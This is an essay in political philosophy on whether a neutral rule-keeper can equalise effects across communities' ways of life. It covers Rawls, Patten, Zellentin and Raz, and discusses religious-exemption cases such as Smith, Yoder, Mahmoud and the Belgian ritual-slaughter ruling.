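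Not every version of neutrality of effect requires the larger payment. Lehning quotes Raz as saying that a neutral state must give people "an equal prospect of realizing" whatever conception they choose, which does seem to require it. Patten's definition concerns changes from a baseline. If the baseline is equal shares, the rule-keeper can leave the farmer and the missionary with 20 each, even though only the farmer can live fully by his ideals. If the baseline is an earlier law that gave missionaries more, a move to equal shares hinders them and calls for an offsetting policy.

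The usual argument against giving more resources to people whose ideals require them is that people are responsible for their ideals. In Sofianopoulos's account, Kymlicka thinks that once the state has corrected undeserved inequalities, people should pay for their way of life according to the burden it places on others, and should consider that burden when choosing it. Patten accepts that there is nothing wrong with adopting a conception of the good that uses a lot of scarce resources, but thinks its adherents cannot call it unfair when they do less well than others under equal treatment.

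The argument is strongest against the missionaries who took up ocean travel, and weaker when a way of life is hard to follow because few people share it. Sofianopoulos imagines the son of Bangladeshi immigrants in Britain, who wants the government to protect his parents' culture. Following that culture means learning another language and practising a less established religion. Sofianopoulos thinks the son may claim religious freedom and a fair income, but not policies that make his culture as likely to be chosen as more established ones. The son could object that Christianity is easier to practise in Britain largely because it arrived first. Sofianopoulos answers that the individual matters morally, not the conception or its community of adherents, and that a minority in a competitive market must adapt. He adds that one may assume immigrants who chose to come are willing to adapt, but their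 choice gives little reason to assume the same of their son, who did not choose where he was born.

The remaining farmers are in a similar position. Their share of the school and meeting house rose from 21 to 30 because 300 other people left, not because their own ideals became more expensive. They could adapt by buying tractors and farming more land for profit, but they would then stop living by their faith. Patten admits that appealing to responsibility does not settle such cases. He thinks they depend on whether fairness is about the resources people receive or about how well their lives go with them.

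## Why equal effects on every way of life are held to be impossible

People who think fairness depends on how well lives go, and not only on shares of resources, have a reason to want neutrality of effect, but few philosophers think it is possible. Zellentin (2009) remarks in *Neutrality as a Twofold Concept* that the idea appears in the literature mostly as a straw man, which critics of neutrality attack and most neutralists don't defend. Some arguments against it would apply to any rule-keeper, while others would apply only to one that lacks enough money or knowledge, or one that cares about letting people choose for themselves.

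### Rawls on institutions and influence

Rawls's argument concerns the basic structure, his name for a society's main institutions working together as one system over time. It runs roughly as follows:

1. People grow up under a basic structure, and it affects which conceptions of the good they meet, admire and find easy to practise.
2. Any basic structure that lasts will therefore influence which conceptions gain adherents and which die out.
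3. Trying to counteract this influence is futile.
4. So no just constitution can be neutral in effect.

Rawls (2001), in *Justice as Fairness*, illustrates the influence with a religion that can survive only if it controls the state and suppresses its rivals. A just society lets people believe in this religion, but it will die out there or shrink to a small group. He also discusses sects that want to live apart from the modern world. The state will require their children to learn that they have freedom of conscience and that leaving the faith is not a crime. Rawls grants that some children will adopt a fully liberal outlook as a result, although nobody intended it, and he thinks the state may have to accept this with regret. Klosko cites this discussion as Rawls's acknowledgement that his view favours liberal doctrines over others.

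The argument so far leaves a gap, because a structure could influence every conception of the good equally. Rawls closes it with a theme from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, that "there is no social world without loss". As Rawls reads him, Berlin thinks that many values are real and worth living by, but that they make conflicting demands on institutions and that no workable set of institutions has room for them all. Rawls therefore calls it too optimistic to think that only unworthy ways of life lose out in a just society.

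Nozick's framework only partly answers Berlin. By dividing people into many communities, it makes room for more ways of life than a single society could hold, but still not for all of them. The religion that needs to control a state could control a community instead. But every community is bound by the framework's rules, including the right to leave. If the religion can keep its members only by punishing those who leave, it will fail in its own community too.

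The rule-keeper could go further and separate the communities completely. It would divide the land once, patrol the borders, and forbid trade, travel and broadcasting between communities. The framework would then have far less influence on what people come to believe, which considerably weakens Rawls's argument. But separation would harm every way of life that depends on contact. The missionaries would have nobody to convert, and the open city would have nobody to admit. Complete separation is trivially neutral if its effects are measured from a baseline of no contact, because it changes nothing, but it strongly favours the farm if the baseline is one where communities trade and visit one another.

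Rawls's claim in *Political Liberalism* that correction is futile is more open to doubt than his claim that influence is unavoidable. One reason to accept it is that every corrective measure is another institution with its own influence. Suppose the farming community loses 40 members because of a new road, and the rule-keeper responds by paying for the farm's school. Depending on outside money may change how the school's children see the outside world, and then the rule-keeper must correct for that as well. But a series of corrections can still reduce the imbalance. If each one removes three-quarters of what remains, the loss falls from 40 members to 10, and then to two or three. Correction is futile only if it usually does about as much damage as it repairs, an empirical claim that may be true of some measures and false of others.

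Raz points out that neutrality can be a matter of degree. Even if all institutions influence people's ideals, some may do so less unevenly than others, and a rule-keeper could look for the least uneven arrangement. A rule-keeper with unlimited resources and perfect foresight could get closer to neutrality of effect than any real government, because it would know in advance what each correction would do, although it would then be harder for it to claim that it never intended the results. Rawls's argument therefore shows at most that neutrality of effect is out of reach for the kinds of government people have known.

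### Claims that exclude one another

The missionary movement and the farming community are both peaceful, and yet they can't both have what they want:

1. The missionaries can live fully by their conception of the good only if they may approach every person.
2. The farmers can live fully by theirs only if no outsider may approach their children.
3. The farmers' children are persons.
4. So no rule about access lets both communities live fully by their conceptions.

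The impossibility is logical, so more wealth or foresight would not remove it. Even complete separation doesn't avoid the conflict, because it gives the farmers everything they ask for and the missionaries nothing.

A rule-keeper can avoid many conflicts of this kind by limiting the domain of neutrality, the set of conceptions to which it owes neutrality. Patten excludes conceptions hostile to other people's self-determination. He argues that people who hold such conceptions contradict themselves when they demand neutrality, because they ask the state to respect their opportunity to shape their own lives by denying that opportunity to others. This excludes raiders and slaveholders, but not the missionaries, who only want to talk. Nor does it easily exclude the farmers, who mainly want others to leave them alone. A critic could say that the farmers are hostile to their own children's self-determination,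 but the farmers would answer that all parents decide what their children hear.

Neutrality of effect requires equal success, not full success, so the conclusion is narrower than it may appear. The rule-keeper could open half of the farm's villages to the missionaries and close the other half. Each side would then get half of what it wanted, and by that measure the rule would be neutral. This solves the problem only if both sides' claims can be partly satisfied. A missionary movement that wants to grow may be content with half the villages, or with a new island of willing listeners as compensation. But if its members believe they must reach every living person, other listeners are no substitute. The farmers may likewise reject partial access because they believe a single sermon can ruin a child.

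Zellentin describes a case from Germany in which splitting the difference seems absurd. The authorities in Baden-Württemberg rejected a young Muslim woman's application to teach in public schools because she intended to wear a headscarf in class, which they said was incompatible with state neutrality. She replied that the rejection infringed her religious freedom and discriminated against Muslims. The Federal Constitutional Court held that existing legislation gave the authorities no basis for rejecting her, and most German states then passed laws on the subject. Some banned all religious symbols for teachers, some allowed all of them, and others banned only symbols they considered political, sexist or fundamentalist. Critics have called each policy non-neutral.

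If wearing a headscarf as a teacher lends support to the view that women should wear one, and not wearing one lends support to the opposite view, then helping both sides equally might mean, as Zellentin puts it, taking the headscarf off and putting it on again every other day. This might balance the effects, but it would satisfy neither side. The teacher would break what she sees as a religious duty on half of all school days, and parents who object to the headscarf would object on the other half.

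### Counting members and conditions

The farm and the city could change equally in popularity only if neither changed at all, and a short calculation extends this to any number of communities. Suppose that everyone belongs to exactly one of n communities, and that a framework rule may change who lives where but not how many people there are. Let d₁ be the difference that the rule makes to the membership of the first community, measured from the chosen baseline, and so on up to dₙ. Each member that one community gains is a member that another has lost, so

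d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ = 0.

If all these differences are equal, each must be zero. The same is true of percentage differences. If every community grew by 5 per cent, the whole population would too, but the rule leaves the population unchanged.

A rule with no net effect on any community's membership is conceivable, so this argument does not quite prove that neutrality is impossible. The rule-keeper could let a farmer leave only when somebody from the city was ready to take her place. She would still have a right to exit, but the wait would be long because few outsiders want to live on the farm. Complete separation also satisfies the equation, as long as the baseline is no contact.

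The calculation assumes that the communities' total membership is fixed. A rule that prevents wars could allow every community to grow by 5 per cent. All the communities could also grow if many people belonged to none of them at the start. But if communities can gain members only from one another, they can't all grow, even if the rule-keeper has unlimited resources.

Realizability works differently, because one community's way of life can become easier without another's becoming harder. A better medicine might help them all. The difficulty is the number of conditions a rule-keeper must meet at once. For the four communities to be equally affected, the effect on the farm must equal that on the city, the effect on the city must equal that on the commune, and the effect on the commune must equal that on the missionaries. That makes three conditions, and for n communities there are n − 1.

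Suppose the rule-keeper can adjust two features of the exit right: the weeks of notice a leaver must give and the number of shares of her community's property she may take. The invented scores below measure how much easier or harder each way of life becomes compared with an agreed baseline.

| Community | Exit right with no notice and no shares | Change for each week of notice | Change for each share taken | Score with two weeks and one share |
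|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm | −2 | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| City | +2 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Commune | 0 | +2 | −3 | +1 |
| Missionaries | +4 | −1 | 0 | +2 |

With two weeks' notice and one share, the farm, the city and the commune come out equal, and the missionaries are one point ahead. No other setting brings all four together. Whatever the notice and the number of shares, these figures always give

farm − 2 × city − commune + 2 × missionaries = 2,

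whereas four equal scores would make the left-hand side zero. Two adjustable features are generally too few to meet three conditions, and a framework with two hundred communities and a handful of adjustable rules will do much worse.

If neutrality comes in degrees, the rule-keeper can still look for the best available setting. With about 2.4 weeks' notice and 1.3 shares, the largest gap between any two communities falls from one point to two-thirds of a point, the smallest these figures allow. But the farm and the missionaries are then both ahead of the city and the commune, whereas before only the missionaries differed from the rest. The rule-keeper therefore also has to choose how to measure neutrality, because the new setting is better if the measure is the size of the largest gap, and the old one is better if it is the number of communities treated alike.

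A rule-keeper with more instruments could close the gap completely. It could tax the missionaries' ships until the missionaries lost a point, which would bring every score to +1 but leave nobody better off. Zellentin reports this "levelling down" as a standard objection to versions of neutrality that equalise people's opportunities to pursue their ideals. If only equality mattered, there would be nothing wrong with hindering people who find their ideals easy to live by. A richer rule-keeper could instead raise the other three communities by a point. With unlimited resources, it could design a separate measure for each community and adjust them all as communities formed and changed. The number of conditions is thus an obstacle to a simple framework, but money and knowledge can largely remove it. The rule-keeper would then be managing each community individually, and few of its rules would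 still be common to all.

Money is less useful when a way of life needs people. Patten imagines a town that opens a field to any team sport. Many residents want to play softball and only a handful want to play cricket, so the softball players now have somewhere to play, but the cricketers still don't have enough players for a proper game. Giving them free bats would not help, because they need more cricketers. A person can play both games, but nobody can live full-time both on the farm and in the city. If five communities each need 1,000 full-time members to survive and there are only 4,000 people, no change to the rules can sustain all five.

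### Offsets that steer people's choices

Even the basic liberties, such as freedom of religion, speech and association, affect ways of life unequally. Patten takes this point from Kymlicka and from Arneson's *Liberal Neutrality on the Good: An Autopsy* (2003). Where the law protects these liberties, boring and unpopular ways of life lose people whom a different legal system would have locked in. Zellentin attributes to Kymlicka the further point that liberty is harder on ways of life that need cooperation. A hermit can live as he likes without persuading anyone, but a socialist who wants to live in a community of equals has to find others who want the same and will keep wanting it.

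Suppose, then, that the rule-keeper tries to protect these liberties and equalise popularity as well. The trouble it runs into can be set out in steps:

1. When people are free to choose, some conceptions of the good lose adherents.
2. Neutrality of effect, measured by popularity, requires the rule-keeper to offset the losses.
3. It can do so only by changing what people choose or by preventing them from acting on their choices.
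4. The point of neutrality was to keep the rule-keeper from steering people between conceptions of the good.
5. So a rule-keeper that achieves neutrality of effect in this way defeats the purpose of being neutral.

The third step is stronger than it looks, because people can live in a community without sharing its conception of the good. If the rule-keeper paid the 300 people who left the farm to go back, the farm would have 1,000 residents again, but perhaps only 700 believers. To restore the farm's popularity, the rule-keeper would have to change what the 300 believe. Arneson notes that some theorists regard government neutrality as the natural extension of religious tolerance. On their view, it would be strange to pursue neutrality by trying to change people's faith.

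A defender of neutrality of effect could reply that steering people back is acceptable if the rules first steered them away. This is fair when the rule-keeper created the attraction, for instance by paying families to move to the city. Offering the same payment to families who move to the farm then removes a distortion. But the exit right in the earlier example only let 300 people do what they already wanted to do, so to cancel its effect the rule-keeper would have to work against their wishes rather than undo its own earlier pressure. The self-defeat argument is therefore stronger against offsetting the effects of liberties than against offsetting those of subsidies and roads.

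More depends on the fourth step, which assumes that neutrality exists for the sake of individual choice. The farmers may instead want neutrality so that their community can survive. A policy that steered people back to the farm would not defeat that purpose, although it would be hard on the people it steered. Patten observes that liberals are not embarrassed by the unequal effects of liberty and don't think the state owes special compensation to those who do badly under it. He correctly infers that liberals recognise no general duty to be neutral in effect, but the fact that liberals believe this gives the farmers no reason to agree.

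Compensation in money avoids most of the self-defeat objection, because it can make a way of life easier without trying to win it followers. After the others left, the school and meeting house cost each of the 700 remaining farmers an extra 9 a year. The rule-keeper could cover this for 6,300 a year, and the farmers could afford their institutions as before. If the city's 1,300 members funded it, each would pay a little under 5. Some people might stay on the farm because of the subsidy, but nobody would have tried to change their minds.

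Philosophers nevertheless give several reasons for limiting compensation. Rawls considers a proposal to fund religious freedom according to what each person's religion requires. Believers who must go on pilgrimages or build cathedrals would receive more than believers whose duties cost little. He predicts this would lead to deep religious controversy, if not civil strife. His prediction depends on scarcity, because the believers with cheap duties resent paying for someone else's cathedral. A rule-keeper with unlimited resources could build the cathedral without taking anything from them, though they might still object to honouring a faith they think false.

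Another difficulty, which Zellentin attributes to Raz, is that compensation is often costly and inappropriate. Zellentin asks how a state should compensate motor-sport enthusiasts for speed limits. It could broadcast more Formula 1 races, but it is hard to see why treating citizens fairly would require that. Some losses also can't be made good with money. The farm can use 6,300 a year to keep its school open, but the rule-keeper can't buy back what a mother loses when her daughter moves to the city.

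### Impossible, impracticable and undesirable

Philosophers often move between these three charges without saying so. Rawls concludes in *Political Liberalism* that no just constitution can be neutral in effect, and in *Justice as Fairness* he calls neutrality of influence impracticable. The word "just" matters, because an unjust constitution that tied people to the communities of their birth might hold every community's membership steady for generations. Zellentin lists feasibility, liberty, expensive tastes and arbitrary baselines as the reasons that defenders of neutral justification give for rejecting neutrality of outcomes. Feasibility concerns whether a state could achieve equal effects, liberty and expensive tastes mainly concern whether it should, and arbitrary baselines concern whether the demand for equal effects has a definite meaning.

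A rule-keeper cannot fully satisfy both the missionaries and the farmers, or enable every community to gain members when they can gain them only from one another, so it is not at fault for failing to do either. It still has to explain the division it chose, because it could have opened more or fewer of the farm's villages.

Equal effects are impracticable today, but they may not remain so. The influence of institutions is difficult to trace and correct, and a few adjustable rules can't balance the interests of many communities, but both problems shrink as a rule-keeper gains knowledge and resources. In the meantime, a rule-keeper that can't equalise the effects of its rules may still be able to offset some of them, for example by moving a market day or paying for a school. Zellentin thinks that neutralists who care only about justification have given up too much, and that a concern for outcomes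 is plausible in some limited circumstances.

A rule-keeper that has the means to offset the farm's losses by steering people back, but refuses to, is judging that people's freedom to choose matters more than the survival of the farm as its members know it. That judgement may be right, but the farmers are entitled to hear it stated and defended. If the rule-keeper instead tells them that nothing could have been done, their elders can reply that nobody left under the old law.

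## Neutrality of treatment and exemptions for burdened communities

A rule-keeper that can't make every way of life equally successful can still try to give each one equal help. Patten calls this standard neutrality of treatment. Unlike neutrality of effect, it compares what the state contributes rather than the results. A state violates it when its policies accommodate some conceptions of the good more than others. To accommodate a conception is to do something that, combined with whatever else its followers need, will probably make it more successful.

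Patten offers neutrality of treatment as an alternative to standards based on intention and to neutrality of effect. Standards based on intention permit a state to establish a church if it does so only to keep order, and almost no policy is neutral in its effects.

### Equal contributions

Patten begins with a philanthropist who has money for two worthy projects. She could divide it to bring them as close as possible to equal success, or she could give each the same amount. Money helps only because of what it can buy, but she can count it without waiting to see what the projects achieve.

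A state might tax the goods used in one way of life at 15 per cent and those used in a rival way of life at 25 per cent. Patten says this accommodates the rival way of life less, even if the state doesn't think it inferior and the tax doesn't change how many people follow either. The policy could therefore be neutral in its intentions and in its effect on each way of life's popularity, and still treat people unequally.

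The field open to any team sport is the reverse case, because softball players and cricketers receive the same permission but benefit unequally. Patten thinks most people would agree that the town isn't taking sides. He makes the same point about the basic liberties, which don't favor the activities some people value over those others value. By this reasoning, the exit right is neutral in treatment, although 300 people left the farm when it came into force and nobody left the city.

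### Three strategies

Patten describes three ways for a state to treat conceptions of the good neutrally, and each can become a rule between communities.

Under the first strategy, privatization, the state makes general rules that apply to everyone and otherwise neither helps nor hinders the activities that people value. Patten's examples are the basic liberties, the separation of church and state, and the use of markets to distribute goods. Between communities, the rule-keeper would give no community money, goods or special regulations. It would stop raids, protect people who leave and enforce contracts, while the missionaries paid for their own ships and the farmers for their own seed. This is close to Nozick's framework. Patten considers privatization the purest of the strategies, but he accepts that people with unusual tastes may do badly in a market even if they start with a fair share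 of resources.

A state can also provide things that almost everyone finds useful, which Patten calls generic entanglement. A city that sends a fire engine to a burning synagogue helps a religious institution without favouring it, because it would do the same for a mosque or a chess club. Patten regards schools and health care as less pure examples. As a framework rule, this would allow the rule-keeper to provide only what every community has a use for, on the same terms for all. Flood defences and warnings about epidemics would probably qualify. Alexander's UniGov sends every child a teacher to explain how to leave their community. That would not qualify, even though every community gets the same lesson, because the farmers have no use for it.

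Evenhandedness, the remaining strategy, allows the state to support particular ways of life if it does something roughly equivalent for their rivals. A local government that builds a skateboard park should also do its best to provide skating rinks, swimming pools and squash courts. Giving everybody a voucher for any private club would instead be generic entanglement. A rule-keeper following the evenhanded strategy could build a harbour for the missionaries if it also built something comparable for each of the other communities, such as a grain store for the farm. Patten links this strategy to the rights of religious and cultural minorities.

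These strategies all satisfy neutrality of treatment, but they can affect a community very differently. Suppose a rule-keeper must decide when its courts will sit, and the farmers may not do business on their sabbath. It could hold hearings every day and let people arrange their own affairs, but then a farmer might lose her case because she wasn't there. It could let everyone refuse hearings on one weekday of their choice. Or it could close the courts on the holy day of every community that has one, and find something comparable for communities that have none. Patten doesn't say how to choose between strategies, though he grants in a footnote that intentions or effects might help.

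### Whether help can be measured without its effects

Patten sees that his standard would become neutrality of effect if two forms of help could be compared only by their results. He needs a measure of what the state contributes that doesn't depend on how successful each way of life becomes.

To divide money equally, someone must decide whether to count it per community or per person. Suppose the rule-keeper has 20,000 to divide between the 700 remaining farmers and the 1,300 people in the city. If each community gets 10,000, that is about 14.3 per farmer and 7.7 per city resident. If each person gets 10, the farm receives 7,000 and the city 13,000. Both divisions are equal, and neither is based on results. Patten's concern with what the state owes to individuals suggests equal sums per person, but a school costs much the same whether 700 or 1,300 people pay for it.

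Rules are harder to compare than sums of money, because people can describe the same rule in different ways. A ban on horse-drawn carts affects only the farmers, but a ban on vehicles slower than 20 kilometres an hour removes the same carts while applying to everyone. Patten gives a similar example of a town that spends public money on an expensive lacrosse facility and nothing on other pastimes. The town could reply that it has favoured nobody, since anyone may take up lacrosse. He answers that people have an interest in pursuing the conception of the good they actually hold, and that many taxpayers don't care about lacrosse.

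That answer seems right, and it also applies to the ban on slow vehicles, since the farmers could in theory buy lorries. But it makes the case of the field less clear. Permission to play any team sport is useless to a resident who wants to graze a goat there. The town treats all team sports equally but treats the goat-keeper worse than the softball players. Whether its policy is neutral depends on how wide a range of activities we compare, and Patten's definition doesn't specify the range.

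The rule-keeper also needs to know what counts as help. If it offered every community an identical radio mast, the city would be pleased and the farmers appalled. To recognize that the masts were unequal help, it would have to know how a mast affects life on the farm, so it can't ignore effects completely. But it can ask whether a community's members have a use for something, and then compare how much it gives each community without asking how well each does as a result.

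This works well for money and taxes, fairly well for services such as firefighting, and least well for evenhandedness. Suppose the rule-keeper spends 5,000 on the missionaries' harbour, which is enough to finish it, and 5,000 on the farmers' grain store, which would cost 10,000. The spending is equal, but the farmers can't use a half-built store. If the rule-keeper pays for the other half for that reason, it has begun to equalise usefulness, which is an effect. Evenhandedness, the strategy that does most for minority communities, is therefore the hardest to keep separate from neutrality of effect.

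### Zellentin's two elements

Zellentin also thinks neutral reasons are necessary but not enough. She argues neutrality always has two elements. One is "hands-off", the idea that some matters are none of the state's business. The other is equality, which requires the state to show equal concern for people with different conceptions of the good. The relative weight of the two elements depends on the context.

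She illustrates the need for both with a school that has a good neutral reason to introduce uniforms, because some of its pupils are very rich and others very poor. Any colour would serve the purpose. A few children hate red, but the head teacher likes it, and the school chooses red without asking anyone. Zellentin thinks the decision is not fully neutral, even though nobody has ranked one way of life above another. She accepts that every colour will annoy somebody, but thinks an inconvenience becomes morally important when the school could have avoided it, the same group keeps losing, and that group had no fair chance to argue for something else.

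Zellentin concludes that a state needs a neutral reason for having a rule, but may consider people's conceptions of the good when deciding how to implement it. For example, there might be a neutral reason for having a weekly day of rest but none for choosing one day over another. She thinks it would be wasteful to choose the day by throwing dice when people could explain which day matters to them and why.

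Zellentin's test is easier to apply to the cart ban than Patten's, because it doesn't require anyone to measure how much help each community receives. It asks whether lamps or a separate lane would have prevented the accidents, whether the farmers also lost the last few decisions about the roads, and whether anybody consulted them. She quotes the legal scholar W. Cole Durham Jr., who observes that legislators often burden a little-known religious group out of ignorance, not malice, which is a good reason to consult such groups. But the other communities might hear the farmers out and still vote for an unfair ban. Patten's standard is more useful in that case, because he looks at the content of the rule itself. Zellentin also admits that her two elements can conflict, as they do over headscarves for teachers, and her account clarifies that dispute but doesn't resolve it. A teacher without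 a headscarf fits the hands-off element better, because she doesn't promote a religion, but a ban on headscarves keeps some women out of the profession.

Kurtz (2007), in *Liberalism and Ethical Life*, also looks for a position between neutral justification and equal effects. She objects that a state that considers only its justifications is not accountable for how it interferes with people's values, and that a state that must avoid unequal interference is stuck with the status quo. She would allow interference within limits, provided the state can adequately justify the interference itself. Under this standard, the rule-keeper would have to justify what the cart ban does to the farm, not just point out that it makes the roads safer.

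### Courts on neutral laws with unequal effects

American judges have argued for decades about how the First Amendment's protection of the free exercise of religion applies to general laws that mainly burden one religious group. The Supreme Court's *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025) draws on several earlier decisions on this question.

*Employment Division v. Smith* (1990) concerned two drug counsellors in Oregon who were fired for taking peyote, a hallucinogenic cactus, at a ceremony of the Native American Church. Oregon refused them unemployment benefits. Its criminal law banned peyote for everyone, with no exception for worship. The Supreme Court ruled for Oregon. The Congressional Research Service's *Fulton v. Philadelphia* quotes the Court's central holding, that religious freedom doesn't excuse anyone from obeying a "valid and neutral law of general applicability". Earlier decisions had sometimes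 demanded more from the government. Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote the opinion, explained some of them as cases about systems such as unemployment benefits, in which officials judge each applicant individually.

*Smith* comes close to making neutrality of aim sufficient. If a law is general and nobody designed it to target a religion, its unequal effects ordinarily give believers no constitutional claim. Scalia accepted that legislators would be less likely to make exceptions for uncommon practices than for common ones. He thought this was better than having judges weigh the importance of every law against that of every belief.

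Three years later, in *Church of the Lukumi Babalu Aye v. City of Hialeah* (1993), the justices considered laws that were not neutral. The church practises Santeria, which combines African traditions with Roman Catholicism and includes animal sacrifice. The First Amendment Encyclopedia reports that after the church announced plans for a house of worship in Hialeah, Florida, the city council passed four ordinances against ritual sacrifice. According to the Berkley Center's *Church of the Lukumi Babalu Aye, Inc. v. City of Hialeah*, these covered killing an animal in "any type of ritual" intending to eat it, but exempted commercial establishments and certain farmers. A federal district court upheld the ordinances, but the Supreme Court unanimously struck them down because the council had targeted a religious practice.

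The justices could infer the councillors' aim from what the city still allowed. People in Hialeah could hunt, fish and exterminate rats, so the city evidently objected to something other than killing animals. Exceptions can therefore be good evidence of a rule's aim. If the communities banned horse-drawn carts for being slow but allowed the city's equally slow street-sweepers, the farmers would have grounds to doubt that safety was the reason. The legal scholar Karst stresses in *Religious Freedom and Equal Citizenship* that the church's victory was limited. Hialeah may still forbid cruelty and protect public health if its rules are necessary for those purposes and don't apply only to religious practices.

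The US decision most relevant to a community like the farm is an older one, *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), which concerned a law that required children to attend school until they were 16. Three Amish fathers refused to send their children after the eighth grade. As the Supreme Court later summarised the case, the fathers believed that high school taught values contrary to the Amish way of life. They won an exemption. The justices agreed that high school would take the children away from their community during adolescence and press them to conform to their classmates, and that this would substantially interfere with their religious development.

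Wisconsin did not pass its school law to harm the Amish, but the justices in *Yoder* wrote that a rule that looks neutral can fail to be neutral in practice if it unduly burdens a religion. They asked whether a particular burden was too heavy given the state's reasons for imposing it. They did not require equal effects, since Wisconsin did not owe the Amish new members or money.

### *Mahmoud* and the limits of the Amish exemption

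For many years it was unclear how far *Yoder* reached. In the 2022–23 school year, the school board of Montgomery County, Maryland, introduced storybooks with gay and transgender themes for pupils as young as kindergarten. The board at first told parents when teachers would use the books and let children leave the room. It ended this within a year, saying it couldn't accommodate the growing number of opt-out requests without serious disruption. Muslim, Catholic and Ukrainian Orthodox parents sued.

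The district court accepted that the lessons might make the parents less likely to succeed in raising their children in their faith, but still ruled against them. It thought *Yoder* applied only to the unusual circumstances of the Amish. An appeals court also ruled for the board, partly because the record contained little evidence of how teachers used the books.

The Supreme Court reversed this decision by six votes to three and held that the parents were entitled to a preliminary injunction. While the case continued, the board would have to notify them before using the books and excuse their children from those lessons. The majority thought that the books presented some beliefs as ones to celebrate and others as ones to reject, and that young children tend to trust their teachers. It treated *Yoder* as a general principle, under which a law that imposes the kind of burden the Amish faced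 must satisfy strict scrutiny even if it is neutral and general. Under that test, the government must show that its policy serves an interest of the highest order and is narrowly tailored to it. The board failed to show this, largely because it still let pupils miss other lessons and activities, including a unit on sex education.

The board had also argued that unhappy parents could use private schools or teach their children at home. The Supreme Court replied that the government may not require people to accept a burden on their religion in order to receive a public benefit. One mother, whose daughter has Down syndrome, expected that replacing the public school's services would cost at least $25,000 a year. A rule-keeper might similarly tell farmers who object to a common school that they are free to build their own. Doing so would be expensive if they also had to pay for the common school.

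The decision does not make it unconstitutional merely to expose children to ideas that contradict their faith, according to the legal news site SCOTUSblog. Courts must consider the parents' beliefs, the children's ages, and whether the school presents its material neutrally or with hostility toward religious views. Justice Sonia Sotomayor thought the decision went much too far. In her dissent, quoted in National Review, she warned that it "constitutionalizes a parental veto power over curricular choices" that had long belonged to the democratic process.

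### Slaughter without stunning in Belgium

European judges reached a different result in a case where the rules' aims looked neutral but their effects were very unequal. Many Jews and Muslims understand their dietary rules to require that an animal be conscious when the slaughterer cuts its throat. Belgian law used to exempt ritual slaughter from the general duty to stun animals first. In 2017 and 2018, the regional parliaments of Flanders and Wallonia ended the exemption and required that ritual slaughter use reversible stunning, which doesn't kill the animal.

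Muslim and Jewish organisations and individuals challenged the laws at the European Court of Human Rights. In *Executief van de Moslims van België and Others v. Belgium* (2024), the court unanimously found that the laws violated neither their freedom of religion nor the ban on discrimination in exercising it. The court accepted that the laws interfered with religious practice, but held for the first time that a state may restrict religious practice to protect animal welfare, which it treated as part of public morals. It gave weight to how carefully the parliaments had looked for a compromise, and noted that believers could still obtain meat from places where slaughter without stunning remained legal.

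The Belgian parliaments regulated a method of slaughter, which differs substantially from what Hialeah's council did in singling out ritual killing. Still, the applicants pointed out that hunters and anglers also kill animals without stunning them. The court answered that the two situations aren't comparable, whereas in *Lukumi* the freedom to hunt and fish had counted against the city. Someone always has to decide which activities to compare, as with the softball players and the goat-keeper.

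Reversible stunning is also only a partial accommodation. It helps believers who object to killing the animal before the cut, but to those who think the animal must be fully conscious, the law looks much the same as a ban. Whether the law is neutral in aim depends on why animal suffering matters. If animals have a claim not to suffer, the parliaments were protecting them from harm and had no need to rank anyone's way of life. If the law merely reflects the majority's view of decent behaviour, a religious minority could fairly object that the majority has imposed its own morality.

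### What an exemption does

An exemption leaves a rule in force for most people and lifts it for those it would burden most. The political theorist Brian Barry argued in *Culture and Equality* (2001) that exemptions are seldom justified. He reasoned that if the case for a rule is strong enough, everyone should obey it, and if it isn't, the legislature should usually repeal it. Patten cites Barry among the theorists who think neutrality counts against religious and cultural accommodations, but believes they are mistaken.

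A rule and an exemption from it can both make sense. Suppose 400 slow vehicles use the shared roads and together cause 20 accidents a year, and 20 of them are the farmers' carts. If all are equally dangerous, a complete ban prevents 20 accidents a year. A ban that exempts the carts prevents 19 and lets the farmers live as their faith requires. The case for repeal is weak because it would bring back all 20 accidents, and the case for refusing the exemption is weak because it would prevent only one more. The answer would change if the farmers owned 300 of the vehicles, because exempting them would then allow 15 accidents a year.

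Allowing exemptions from a rule makes it harder to refuse one. Philadelphia stopped referring foster children to a Catholic agency that would not certify same-sex couples as foster parents, but the city's contract let officials grant individual exceptions to its rule against discrimination. Barrett (2021), in *Fulton v. City of Philadelphia*, agreed with her fellow justices that this discretion triggered strict scrutiny and that the city could not satisfy it, so she saw no need to decide whether to overrule *Smith*. The same doctrine would give anyone enforcing a rule an awkward incentive to allow no exceptions, since a rule without them is easier to defend in court.

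### Who decides which burdens count

If the farmers get an exemption for their carts, the city's racing enthusiasts may ask for one from the speed limit. Somebody has to judge whether the two burdens are equally serious, and a judge who considers farm life noble and racing silly will not be neutral in aim.

One reply is that the judge can use neutral criteria. Patten suggests several features that make a commitment especially weighty. It may be so central that a person who can't fulfil it will fail in many of her other aims. It may be non-negotiable, so that she would feel she was breaking an obligation. Or it may affect whether others recognise her as a full member of society, which is how he explains the harm of denying marriage to same-sex couples. None of these requires the judge to think the commitment is good. For religious commitments, he would allow a burden only if it is the least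 burdensome way to achieve a compelling goal, a test close to strict scrutiny.

By these criteria, the farmers have a good claim to an exemption for their carts if their faith forbids engines and they can't reach a market without them. The racing enthusiasts probably have a weaker claim, since few of them would feel that driving slowly betrayed anyone.

Scalia rejected this approach in *Smith* because he thought judges had no more business deciding whether a belief is central to a religion than deciding whether an idea is important enough to deserve free speech protection. The objection has some force. If the rule-keeper accepts whatever the farmers tell it, every community has a reason to describe all its habits as sacred, but if it investigates, it ends up interpreting other people's religions. It could look at what members have already given up for a practice, as some parents in *Mahmoud*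 had done by paying for private schools. This is better evidence than their word, but poor communities have less to give up and so would look less devout than rich ones.

The criteria also suit some ways of life better than others. Members of a faith with fixed duties can easily point to an obligation that a rule would make them break. A person in the open city who has built her own view of life from music, friendship and long walks may care about it just as much but have no duty to cite. The justices drew this distinction in *Yoder* when they wrote that the Amish would have had no religious claim if they had simply rejected the majority's values, as the writer Henry David Thoreau did when he went to live alone at Walden Pond. By that standard, the farmers could win an exemption that the commune could not, even if both wanted to keep their teenagers out of the same school for much the same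 reasons. A rule-keeper that used Patten's criteria could at least consider the commune's request, because Patten gives special weight to moral outlook, family and culture as well as religion.

An exemption can also shift a burden onto others. When the farmers keep their carts, other drivers accept one more accident a year. If the farmers asked for an exemption from the exit right, they could truthfully say that staying together is central to their faith and that nothing could replace it, but the burden would fall on the 300 people who want to leave. Justice William Douglas saw a similar problem in *Yoder* and dissented in part, because the majority had decided for the parents without finding out what most of the children wanted.

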